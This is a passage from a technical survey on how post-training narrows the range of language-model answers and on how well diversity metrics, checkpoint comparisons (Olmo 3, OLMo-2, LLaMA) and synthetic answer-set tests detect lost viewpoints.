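Reward gaps often come from disagreement between people. Under the usual statistical model of preferences, if a share $p$ of raters prefers one answer, the reward gap is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that the optimum under a training penalty of strength $\beta$ then raises each side's support to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, an 80:20 split becomes odds of $4^{10}$ to 1, about a million to one. They put typical values of $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives an example in which a model trained without any penalty would turn even a 51:49 preference into 100:0. By the formula above, a penalty of $\beta=0.01$ still turns it into about 98:2.

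Researchers disagree about how to describe the penalty's role in this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer that the reference model can produce. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the reward term and holds that the penalty only counteracts it. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty, because a single number $\beta$ controls both how varied the model is and how closely it must follow the reference. All three accounts are compatible with the same formula. The proof is correct, but a nonzero probability can be tiny. In the 80:20 example, the minority answer keeps a probability of about one in a million, so an auditor would need around three million samples for a 95% chance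 of seeing it at least once.

The formula also implies that tuning preserves variety the reward ignores. Suppose the reward depends on an answer's stance but not its wording. Every answer with the same stance then gets the same multiplier, so the model keeps its full variety of phrasing within each stance while the balance of stances shifts from 50:50 to 88:12. A metric that responds mainly to phrasing would hardly move. Real reward models do react to wording, and phrasing can narrow too, but the formula doesn't require phrasing and stance to narrow together.

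In an experiment with chat models, GX-Chen and colleagues found that diversity scores moved in opposite directions. They trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, and with their own method, MARA. MARA raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, so that all good answers are equally likely at the optimum. The researchers collected ten answers to each test prompt and measured EAD, mean embedding distance and the number of functionally distinct answers.

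| Model | EAD | Embedding distance | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA (forward KL) | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

After GRPO, EAD was a fifth higher and embedding distance was an eighth lower. The number of distinct answers changed little relative to its standard error of about 0.25. A developer could therefore report a gain, a loss or no difference, depending on the metric they chose. MARA produced the highest number of distinct answers, but its embedding distance was the same as GRPO's.

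### Why a small KL divergence doesn't help

The training objective already contains a measure of how far the model has moved, so a developer might offer a small KL divergence as proof that little was lost. Take the reference distribution, delete a view with share $p$, and scale up everything else in proportion. Each remaining answer becomes $1/(1-p)$ times as likely, and the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\ln\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

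Deleting a view that makes up 2% of the reference model's output produces a divergence of 0.02 nats. With $\beta=0.05$, the penalty is 0.001 units of reward. Deletion improves the training objective once the view's answers score lower than the rest by slightly more than $\beta$. A divergence of one nat would be enough to delete views that together made up 63% of the reference model's output.

As *MaD-RL* (2026) points out, the forward KL divergence, here $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the reference distribution contains. The reverse KL divergence, which the usual objective uses, doesn't. But even forward KL rises little when a view is almost eliminated. Cutting a view's share from 2% to 0.002% adds only 0.12 nats. GX-Chen and colleagues also show that using forward KL as the penalty leads to a different optimum,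 which can still concentrate on one kind of answer.

A small divergence protects common views. By Pinsker's inequality, no view's share can change by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a divergence of 0.02 nats limits every change to ten percentage points, and a view with a 40% share keeps at least 30%. The same limit doesn't protect a view with a 2% share. To rule out a drop of more than a quarter, from 2% to below 1.5%, the divergence would have to stay under about 0.0007 nats, and training could then change almost nothing.

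### What a score can prove

A diversity score depends only on the distribution of a model's answers as the metric represents them. If two models' scores differ by more than sampling error can explain, those distributions must differ. A fall in embedding distance can therefore prove that something changed, though the model may only have stopped producing nonsense. Different distributions can also have the same score, so equal scores don't prove that nothing changed.

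There is one case in which a high score does prove that every view is present. Fix a list of $K$ views in advance and sort every answer into one of them. If the rarest view has share $q$, the entropy is highest when the others divide the rest equally, so it can't exceed

$$-q\ln q-(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{K-1}.$$

If the entropy is above this value, every view has a share larger than $q$. With three views, the maximum entropy is 1.099. An entropy above 0.693 proves that all three views occur, above 0.777 that each has a share of at least 2%, and above 0.949 that each has at least 10%. The list of views must stay fixed, because newly formed groups can hide the loss of a view, as in the compulsory-voting example. The estimated entropy must also exceed the threshold by a margin that allows for sampling error.

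This proof is sound, but it would apply to few models. The model with shares of 70%, 28% and 2% expresses all three views, yet its entropy of 0.684 is below even the lowest threshold. If the questions were neutral, the proof covers only default range, and Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, note that this doesn't settle steerable range. Calculating the entropy also requires counting how often each view occurs, and comparing those counts with the baseline, view by view, tests the certificate condition without the score.

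## Tests on sets of answers whose diversity is known

The arithmetic shows that a diversity score can miss the loss of a view, but not how often the standard metrics do so on real text. To find out, researchers build sets of answers whose diversity they control and check whether a metric detects the difference. Tevet and Berant proposed a general procedure for this. The tester chooses a parameter $d$ that controls one aspect of diversity, has a person or a model write answer sets at different values of $d$, scores every set, and computes the rank correlation between the scores and $d$. For film reviews, they suggest, $d$ could be the number of different sentiments in a set. A metric that tracked this $d$ would measure the range of sentiment. The two parameters they tested, sampling temperature and an instruction to vary the content or keep it the same, were cruder.

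### Temperature and content

Both tests used three writing tasks: ending a short story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a three-word opening taken from film dialogue. In the temperature test, language models wrote ten answers per prompt at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. In the content test, each crowdworker wrote five answers to a prompt, as different in content and structure as possible, then picked one and reworded it five times without changing its meaning. This gave 100 varied and 100 repetitive sets for each task, including the two sets of replies about the first 20 minutes quoted earlier. In both tests, other workers rated the diversity of each set from one to five, with ten ratings per set.

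The table gives rank correlations. Distinct-n here is an average over sequences of one to five words, and Sentence-BERT is an embedding model used to compute mean pairwise distance.

| Test and scorer | Story endings | Replies | Three-word openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature: distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Temperature: Sentence-BERT | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Temperature: human raters | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
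| Content: distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Content: Sentence-BERT | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Content: human raters | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n tracks temperature better than people's judgments do, but it tracks content much worse. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mostly changes the surface of a text. In one of their examples, the story to be completed is about a man who sees a fire next door and calls the authorities. At a temperature of 0.25, nearly every ending is "It was a fire." At 1.1, the endings contain many new word sequences, such as "It turned out to be a mechanic", but hardly any new endings make sense. A developer who chose the metric that best tracks temperature would therefore pick one of the worst at detecting a change in content.

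A perfect metric could reach a correlation of 1 on the temperature test, because temperature took a hundred values. Content had only two levels, so a metric that separated them perfectly would reach about 0.87 ($\sqrt3/2$) if no two sets had the same score. Human raters came close to 0.87 on story endings. Dividing distinct-n's content correlations by 0.87 raises them to between 0.38 and 0.66, which is still well below its correlations with temperature.

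Tevet and Berant also chose the best cut-off for each metric and counted how many sets fell on the correct side, where guessing would get half right. Distinct-n was right for 67% to 77% of sets, Sentence-BERT for 79% to 90%, and human raters for 81% to 95%. These figures are for single sets, and averaging over many prompts makes a metric more sensitive. If the scores follow a bell curve, 67% correct means the two groups' averages are about 0.9 standard deviations apart, which a comparison with 100 prompts per model would easily detect. So even distinct-n would probably drop measurably if a model went from five different replies to five rewordings of one reply on every prompt, as long as nothing else about its wording changed.

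Preference tuning changes wording, so it matters how a metric performs when wording doesn't indicate whether the content is varied. Tevet and Berant collected 6,000 sets in the same way, called McDiv, and extracted a harder subset, McDiv-nuggets. They sorted the sets by distinct-n, cut the list into groups of forty, and kept equal numbers of varied and repetitive sets from each group. In the 3,000 sets that remained, distinct-n has zero correlation with content diversity by construction. Sentence-BERT scored 0.68 to 0.80 on all of McDiv but only 0.53 to 0.73 on the subset, so some of its success had come from differences in wording. On a sample of 200 sets per task from the subset, human raters scored 0.70 to 0.84 and Sentence-BERT 0.60 to 0.75.

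Human ratings are an imperfect reference too. In Tevet and Berant's pilot runs, people gave low diversity ratings to varied sets that were badly written. Tevet and Berant therefore had workers rate the quality of one answer first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. The same problem may have affected *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), in which evaluators rated sets of five stories. One of the three training methods did relatively worse on diversity in these ratings than on the automatic metric. The paper suggests that poor stories lowered the ratings.

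### When the sentences stop making sense

Automatic metrics tend to make the opposite mistake and give bad writing high scores. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) tested twelve metrics in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*. Language models had to write four sensible sentences for each short list of words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple", using the words given. The researchers then made repetitive versions of these sets by swapping in paraphrases, and low-quality versions by requesting nonsense or by shuffling the nouns or all the words.

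GPT-4o then rated the diversity of each set from one to five, under instructions not to mistake nonsense for variety. The sets were compared in pairs, with both sets good or both bad, and a metric ranked a pair correctly if its order matched GPT-4o's. For sentences by GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU on three-word sequences ranked 73.5% of the good pairs correctly but only 27.6% of the bad ones, far below the 50% expected by chance. A Vendi Score computed from embeddings ranked 80.2% of the good pairs and 81.1% of the bad ones correctly. Distinct-4, another metric based on word counts, did slightly better on the bad pairs (65.9%) than on the good ones (61.7%).

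A metric that ranks two bad sets correctly may still rank a bad set above a good one. Average embedding distance did this, at 26.8 on the paper's scale for the original sentences and 42.0 for the nonsense. Shuffling every word also raised distinct-4 from 93.0 to 99.9. A tuned model may therefore score lower than its base model just because tuning removed nonsense, which could falsely suggest a loss of range.

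The entropy of two-word sequences failed to detect the loss of diversity in the paraphrased sets. When three of the four sentences had the same meaning, it was 9.66, slightly higher than the 9.52 of the original sets. Chamfer distance, which averages the distance from each sentence to its nearest neighbour, fell from 20.1 to 3.1 when a set held two sentences and a paraphrase of each, but only to 9.5 when it held three versions of one sentence and a single version of another. Both sets contain two meanings, but the second scores higher because the lone sentence has no close neighbour.

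These accuracy figures are only as reliable as GPT-4o's ratings. On 70 pairs, GPT-4o agreed with five linguistically trained annotators 80.6% of the time on average, but those pairs contained only good sentences, so the human check doesn't cover the low-quality results. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly which set was more diverse, it chose the second one in 87% of pairs, even though the order was randomised. They therefore had it rate each set instead, and averaged five runs.

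### A classifier for equivalent answers

Another approach is to have people decide which answers count as the same, then train a classifier to reproduce their decisions. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) did this for *NoveltyBench*, a benchmark of 1,100 prompts that invite many answers. They count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names therefore count as the same. They labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them and tested it on the other 100. The main text reports 79% accuracy, while an appendix reports 71%.

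To score a model, ten of its answers are sampled and sorted into groups one at a time. The classifier compares each new answer with a random member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The score is the final number of groups. This comes closer to counting kinds of answer than any average distance does, but placing one answer can require several comparisons, and the classifier can get any of them wrong.

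As a rough calculation, suppose the classifier is wrong in one comparison out of five, at random and in both directions. Ten equivalent answers would then form about two groups on average, and ten different answers would form between five and six. Losing two of the ten kinds would lower the score by less than one group. Real errors can't be this evenly spread, since the small model Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.7 groups, more than the calculation gives for ten different answers. But the example shows how a classifier that is right four times out of five could hide a moderate loss of diversity.

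Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, compared the classifier with new human judgements. Eleven annotators labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or meaningfully different. The classifier's rank correlation with the majority label was 0.60, compared with 0.63 for a vocabulary measure and 0.78 for embedding distance. The classifier did worst, at 0.13, on questions with many correct answers, such as naming a Spanish-speaking country. These should have been the easiest questions, and the annotators agreed on them 99% of the time.

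LLM judges did better when their instructions specified what counts as a difference for each type of task, such as another correct answer for a factual question or another view for a question of opinion. Three such judges reached correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. This supports deciding which kind of difference to measure before choosing a metric, although the study had only fifteen pairs per type of task. On creative writing, the judges' correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, compared with 0.79 for embedding distance. Jain and colleagues left mathematical strategies out of this check because the annotators lacked the training to judge them. A test of metrics on mathematical approaches is covered later, with the experiments that train for diversity.

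### Predicting each answer from the others

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, propose a metric that needs neither embeddings nor human labels. It measures how well a base model can predict an answer given the other answers to the same prompt. If the answers repeat one another, the last one is easier to predict from the earlier ones than if they differ.

Put the answers $r_1,\dots,r_n$ after the prompt $p$ in random order. The surprise of the $k$-th answer, in bits per byte of text, is

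$$a_k=\frac{-\log_2\theta(r_k\mid p,r_1,\dots,r_{k-1})}{\text{number of bytes in } r_k},$$

where $\theta$ is the probability that the base model assigns. The metric averages this over many random orders and uses the value for the last position, $a_n$. Random characters would also score high, since nothing makes them predictable, so the metric multiplies $a_n$ by a coherence term:

$$D=C\times a_n,\qquad C=2^{-\bar h}.$$

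Here $\bar h$ is the average surprise per byte when the model processes each answer without the others. Gibberish has a high $\bar h$, which makes $C$ small.

With the open model Qwen2.5-3B as the base model, the metric put at most 84.6% of McDiv sets on the correct side of the cut-off, compared with 89.7% for Sentence-BERT. Across nine tasks built from Tevet and Berant's data, it trailed Sentence-BERT by 3 to 17 percentage points. A larger base model didn't improve the results. Even these results may overstate the metric's accuracy, because Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing how several candidates performed on the same data.

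While testing the metric, they found a flaw in McDiv. The repetitive sets should differ from the varied ones only in repetition, but workers tended to pick unusually specific or dramatic answers to reword. In one repetitive set, a basketball team has tied the game, and all five endings say that Harry scored the winning point. In a typical ending from a varied set, a restaurant owner fires a careless cook. In the McDiv-nuggets story sets they examined, the first answer, which the model processed before seeing any others, had a surprise of 1.15 bits per byte in repetitive sets and 0.98 in varied ones. Most of the gap remained when they compared answers of similar length.

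If diverse and repetitive sets also differ in some other property, a metric can tell them apart without measuring diversity. The coherence term scores each answer separately, so it can't detect whether answers repeat one another. Yet on story endings in McDiv-nuggets, it alone classified 64.3% of sets correctly, compared with 63.4% for the full metric and 55.7% for $a_n$. The researchers had matched these sets for distinct-n but not for how predictable each answer was. The sets in any benchmark of this kind can differ in a property that nobody thought to match.

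Khoriaty and colleagues also built five kinds of artificial set, each with ten answers per prompt. The scores with Qwen2.5-3B were:

| Contents of the set | Score |
|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.05 |
| Paraphrases of one coherent text | 0.09 |
| Several kinds of coherent text, such as a recipe, a poem and code | 0.19 |
| Several kinds of text with scrambled words | 0.29 |
| Coherent and incoherent texts mixed | 0.41 |

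The metric correctly scored varied coherent texts above paraphrases and gave random characters a score near zero. The varied coherent texts were meant to score highest, but two sets containing gibberish, the scrambled texts and the mixed set, scored higher. With the much smaller GPT-2 as the base model, the scrambled texts fell below the coherent ones, but the mixed set still came first.

This matters for their test on real checkpoints. They sampled ten answers per prompt from each of four stages of OLMo-2 7B, an open model from the same family as Olmo 3. On 150 everyday instructions, the average score was 0.481 for the base model, 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. The order was the same on 39 prompts from NoveltyBench. EAD and Sentence-BERT distance, computed on the same answers, agreed with the new metric about which sets were more diverse. (The paper's table prints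 a p-value of 1.0 for the drop from SFT to DPO on the everyday instructions, but this must be a misprint, since the text calls the drop significant and the effect is large for 150 prompts.)

About three quarters of the total fall happened during SFT, before any preference tuning. Some of that fall may not reflect a real loss of diversity, because a base model doesn't always answer a bare instruction, so its answers can resemble the mixed sets that the metric overrates. This objection applies less to the smaller drop from SFT to DPO, because both checkpoints follow instructions. But the comparison covers only the openings of answers, because the researchers equalised lengths by cutting all forty answers to a prompt to the length of the shortest. They kept a prompt only if at least 50 bytes remained, which is about nine English words. The scores also fell from stage to stage on the uncut answers,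 though differences in length can affect those scores.

### Small losses and long answers

Most of these tests compare extremes, such as a varied set of answers and five rewordings of one answer. An auditor may need to detect a smaller change, such as a view falling from 20% of answers to 12%. The accuracy figures from the content test give an idea of how much harder that is. Sentence-BERT classified 79% of answer sets correctly, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations between varied and repetitive sets. If tuning caused a full collapse on 5% of prompts and left the rest unchanged, the average score would fall by only 0.08 standard deviations. For that drop to be twice its standard error, an auditor would need about 1,200 prompts for each model if the two models answered separate sets of prompts. With distinct-n, the auditor would need more than 4,000. Even then, a slight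 change in wording on the other 95% of prompts could cancel the drop.

Some tests vary diversity in steps. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) built collections of human-written text from a growing number of subject categories, and its diversity score rose steadily as categories were added. Khoriaty and colleagues mixed between one and ten formats, such as haiku, recipe and legal disclaimer, in sets of twenty texts about rain. The surprise of the last text rose at every step, from 9 bits with one format to 78 with ten. But these formats share very little, so a metric that counts them correctly may still fail to distinguish an essay for compulsory voting from one against it, since the two share most of their vocabulary and can have the same structure.

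The content test also leaves out long answers. The story endings in McDiv average about 50 bytes, a single short sentence, so a change of content changes most of the text. A chatbot's answer to a political question may run to several paragraphs, and the view that tuning removed may have taken up one of them. The test can't show how far losing that view would move an embedding of the whole answer. The people who wrote the test's repetitive sets were also trying to vary their language as they reworded the same content. A tuned model has no such instruction, so it may repeat the wording along with the content, which would make the loss easier to detect, or it may keep varying the wording, as in the test.

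## Measurements at each stage of post-training

Tests on artificial answer sets show what a metric responds to. To find out what training does, researchers apply the same metrics to successive checkpoints of one model. Differences between the checkpoints' answers then come from training rather than a researcher's design. But nobody knows the true change in range beforehand, so when two metrics disagree about a checkpoint, the scores alone don't show which is right.

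### RLHF compared with supervised fine-tuning

Early studies found less varied output after RLHF, but they covered narrow settings and used only word-overlap scores such as Self-BLEU. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) provided the first broad comparison. Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, an open base model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts. SFT used about 120,000 posts with summaries, and the reward model was trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. PPO then optimised the SFT model against that reward, with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$. For general instruction following, they used SFT and RLHF models that the AlpacaFarm project had already built from the same base model.

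"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" samples sixteen answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1. It measures their diversity with expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), mean embedding distance, and a score based on entailment and contradiction. It reports variety among answers to the same prompt as per-input diversity, and variety among answers to different prompts as across-input diversity.

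On summaries, the RLHF model had much lower per-input diversity than the SFT model by both EAD and embedding distance. Across-input diversity also fell, but far less. The entailment score showed no meaningful difference in per-input or across-input diversity, perhaps because two fair summaries of the same post rarely contradict each other.

Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling, which generates sixteen summaries with the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This uses the same reward model as RLHF but no reinforcement learning. Its across-input diversity was at least as high as the SFT model's by EAD and embedding distance, so the reward model alone can't explain why RLHF summaries of different posts resembled each other.

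When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ as high as 1, per-input diversity fell further and the summaries got worse, although in theory a stronger penalty should preserve more variety. Their runs therefore probably ended some way from the theoretical optimum, and a developer can't cite a strong penalty as evidence that variety survived.

Initial experiments on instruction following found no meaningful differences in diversity between the SFT and RLHF models. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the metrics missed a real difference because they were designed for outputs of about a sentence. Instruction-following answers are much longer, and RLHF models tend to write longer ones than other models. But the SFT model may also have had little variety left to lose, because all its training answers came from a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. The experiments can't distinguish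 these explanations, because they started from the SFT checkpoint and didn't measure the base model.

A 2024 workshop paper, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, examined each step of the pipeline and found that supervised and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of whole outputs differently. But researchers needed a family of models with every checkpoint public to measure how much variety a single stage removed.

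### Three training lines from one base model

Olmo 3 is such a family. Karouzos and colleagues compared thirteen of its checkpoints, all with seven billion parameters. One is the base model, and the other twelve belong to three lines of training:

- **Think** has a checkpoint after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Its SFT data consist of reasoning examples from two other models.
- **Instruct** has the same three stages, but its SFT starts from the Think SFT checkpoint and adds about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without reasoning traces.
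- **RL-Zero** skips SFT and DPO. Its six models come from reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or a general mix.

The fifteen tasks cover summarisation, programming, reasoning, instruction following, story writing and questions about values. For most tasks, the researchers used 500 prompts with sixteen answers to each. They removed the Think models' reasoning so that the scores covered only final answers. Their four metrics were EAD, mean embedding distance, the Vendi Score and the entailment score. The table gives the share of the base model's embedding diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

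| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all of the diversity loss came before preference tuning, while the Instruct line lost another 23 percentage points at DPO. DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity remaining after SFT in Think and more than a third in Instruct. The choice of baseline therefore changes what a developer can claim. Think's developers could correctly say that preference tuning removed little diversity by this metric, although the finished model has only 38% of the base model's embedding diversity.

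The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think checkpoint at 38%, so its 62% after SFT is a partial recovery. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery to the broader data. However, a higher average distance doesn't mean that the model regained the kinds of answer it lost in the first round of SFT, because the second round may have taught it different ones. On IFEval and WildBench, the further training lowered embedding diversity.

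Individual tasks can also depart from the average pattern. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the Instruct model's embedding diversity was 0.105 after SFT, rose to 0.141 after DPO, and fell to 0.078 after RLVR. Among correct solutions, RLVR lowered it from 0.137 to 0.074. A reward based only on the final answer doesn't require this narrowing, as the earlier derivation showed.

The RL-Zero result is limited evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because these models also stayed close to the base model in quality. An LLM judge preferred their stories to the base model's in only about half of comparisons. Their rewards did not measure the quality of fiction, so little in training would have changed the stories. Some tasks also showed much larger losses than the 93% average suggests. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models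 lost roughly half of the base model's embedding diversity.

Comparing checkpoints can show at which stage a score changed, but not whether the training method caused the change. Think and Instruct differ in their SFT data, preference pairs and starting points, and the effect of DPO depended on how much variety remained after SFT. Karouzos and colleagues therefore write that the location of the collapse "co-varies" with the data. To isolate the effect of DPO, researchers would have to start it from the same checkpoint with different preference pairs, or use the same pairs with a different method.

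### Scores that move in opposite directions

The stage losses reported above were all measured with embedding distance. Between the base model and the final Think model, embedding distance fell on all fifteen tasks, but EAD, computed on the same answers, rose on ten of them. The contrast is greatest for WritingPrompts, where models write stories, and PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, many of them about values and contested issues.

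| Task and metric | Base | Final Think | Final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: EAD | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Stories: embedding distance | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Stories: Vendi Score | 6.9 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Stories: entailment score | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| PRISM: EAD | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| PRISM: embedding distance | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| PRISM: Vendi Score | 4.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| PRISM: entailment score | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

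Post-training more than tripled the variety of the model's stories as measured by EAD, but reduced it by almost two thirds as measured by embedding distance. A developer who reported only one of these metrics could therefore claim either a large gain or a large loss. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the tuned models express the same content in varied wording, as in the compulsory-voting example.

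Repetition within the base model's answers may explain much of the EAD gain. EAD pools the sixteen answers before counting word sequences, so a sentence repeated within one story lowers the score just as a phrase shared by two stories does. The base model's stories are far apart in embedding space, so they are unlikely to share most of their phrases. Its low score of 0.23 therefore suggests that it often repeated itself within a story. If so, the rise to 0.80 is largely due to better individual stories and is little evidence of whether the stories differ from each other.

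The fall in embedding distance may overstate the loss of range. An LLM judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in 97% of comparisons. Some of the base model's distance may have come from stories that strayed from the prompt or became incoherent, and losing those is not a loss of range. The size of this effect is unknown, because no program can check whether a story is acceptable and the researchers didn't filter the stories by quality. The results still rule out using EAD to argue that the model kept its range, but they don't show that two thirds of the good plots disappeared.

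PRISM comes closer to testing viewpoints. Embedding distance in the Think line fell by 78%, but the entailment score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. A score above 1 indicates net contradiction, which could come from different positions argued in similar language or, as Karouzos and colleagues caution, from incoherence.

A third possibility is that the scores reflect how the researchers calculated them. The entailment classifier works on single sentences, so they compared the first sentence of one answer with the first sentence of another, the second with the second, and so on. PRISM answers averaged 723 words across the models, and after the opening lines, sentences in the same position may cover different points. A pair of unrelated sentences scores about 1, so 1.04 is close to what the metric would give if it mostly compared unrelated sentences. The Instruct model's 0.95 might mean that its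 answers agree more, or only that their layout is more uniform.

The steep fall also occurred outside questions about values. The Think model's embedding distance fell by 80% on XSum, a news summarisation task, slightly more than on PRISM. The fall on XSum might reflect convergence on the main facts of an article, while the fall on PRISM might mean that one view or one layout replaced several, and embedding distance can't distinguish between these cases.

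Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can detect narrowing but "cannot determine which perspectives are lost". They add that a model could score high on diversity while eliminating viewpoints, or score low while preserving the stances that matter. To find out which perspectives were lost, someone would have to label the stance of each answer. Even then, by the sampling formula given earlier, a view absent from all sixteen answers to a prompt could have a 17% share of the model's output for that prompt.

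### Lost errors and lost correct answers

A program can check the answers to six of the tasks, so Karouzos and colleagues could separate two reasons for a fall in diversity. They computed embedding distance once on all sixteen answers to a prompt and once on only the correct answers, when there were at least two. If tuning only removes wrong answers, the first measurement falls and the second doesn't. If the second also falls, the correct answers have become more alike, and they call that part of the fall genuine narrowing.

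The share of the fall in diversity that remained after the researchers excluded incorrect answers varied widely by task. It was 83.4% on IFEval, where each prompt sets checkable requirements for the form of the answer, between 57% and 64% on the three sets of mathematics problems, and 38% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. These shares depend on the calculation. Dividing the average falls in the paper's appendix for the final Think model gives about 95% for IFEval and 65% for MBPP. Genuine narrowing accounts for most of the fall on IFEval by either calculation, but its share on MBPP could be more or less than half.

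According to the published figure, most of the drop in diversity on MBPP came from the model writing fewer incorrect programs, so reporting the whole drop as lost range would greatly overstate the loss. The same correctness filter is useful for programs in general, but it doesn't show whether the remaining programs differ in method or only in variable names.

On IFEval, an answer is correct if it meets requirements such as reaching a minimum length or avoiding a banned word, whatever the quality of its content. A rambling answer from the base model can pass, so the 83.4% may include answers that users would not mind losing.

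The filter also works only if the base model produces enough correct answers. On HumanEval, another programming test, the paper puts genuine narrowing at less than 10%. But the base model solved only 1.6% of these problems at the first attempt, and at least one of its sixteen programs worked on only 14% of them (about 23 of 164), presumably the easier ones. The comparison can't show whether post-training reduced the variety of solutions to the other problems, because the base model had no working solutions to compare.

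On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the Think line's answers narrowed without improving. Their embedding distance fell from 0.35 to 0.08, while accuracy at the first attempt fell from 10.0% to 8.6%. The share of questions with at least one correct answer among the sixteen fell from 28.5% to 19.3%. This share is calculated without an embedding model and directly shows that correct answers had become harder to obtain.

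Embedding distance captures something useful in mathematics, where models whose correct solutions are further apart tend to gain more from majority voting. On one set of algebra problems, the Think model with its reasoning suppressed and the RL-Zero mathematics model both solved about 49% at the first attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct solutions were twice as far apart on average. Taking the majority answer among sixteen samples raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the Think model's by 7. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra distance caused the extra gain, but Karouzos and colleagues found the same relationship across their mathematics tasks.

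### How sampling settings and prompts affect the scores

All these scores depend on both the model and the settings used to sample from it. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95 for every checkpoint. Temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, so values below 1 shift probability towards the likelier tokens. Top-p then keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches 95% and discards the rest.

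Temperature and top-p can both hide a minority view. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" or "No", and "No" has a probability of 20%. A temperature of 0.6 lowers that to 9%. If "No" starts at 10%, the temperature lowers it to 2.5%, "Yes" alone exceeds the top-p limit, and "No" never appears. This happens when "No" starts below a cut-off of just under 15%. If tuning lowers the model's probability of "No" from 20% to 10%, "No" therefore disappears from the samples, even though its probability has only halved. Samples drawn at temperature 1 without top-p, the setting closest to the model's own probabilities, would show that it had halved.

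A developer may still want scores at the settings users get, because those settings determine the range people see by default. These scores measure something different from scores at temperature 1, which Kirk and colleagues used, so percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

Karouzos and colleagues checked one alternative setting, running the base model at the temperature of 1.0 that Olmo 3's developers recommend for it, with a top-p of 0.7. Its average embedding distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32, a small difference next to the 62% loss in the Think line's SFT. EAD changed more, particularly on stories, where it was 0.36 instead of 0.23. They didn't repeat the check on the tuned models, so it doesn't show whether higher temperatures would bring back kinds of answer that appeared lost.

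Differences in prompt format also complicate comparisons between base and tuned models. Developers normally put a tuned model's prompt inside a chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer should begin. A base model usually gets plain text, which it may continue instead of answering, so some of the measured variety comes from differences in which task the model performs. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier work in which the chat template itself reduced diversity, but their own comparisons vary the training and the use of reasoning, not the template. Comparing the SFT and DPO checkpoints largely avoids this problem because both follow instructions.

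They did test one change of format, making the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning, and they conclude that this never recovers diversity. That holds for most tasks, but their scores for summaries contradict it. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse. An LLM judge preferred them to the reference summaries in 12.5% of comparisons, down from 38.2%. Bad answers can raise embedding distance, so the higher score doesn't show that the model regained a range of good summaries, only that the same weights can produce very different scores when the format changes.

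### Tuned models that vary more than people

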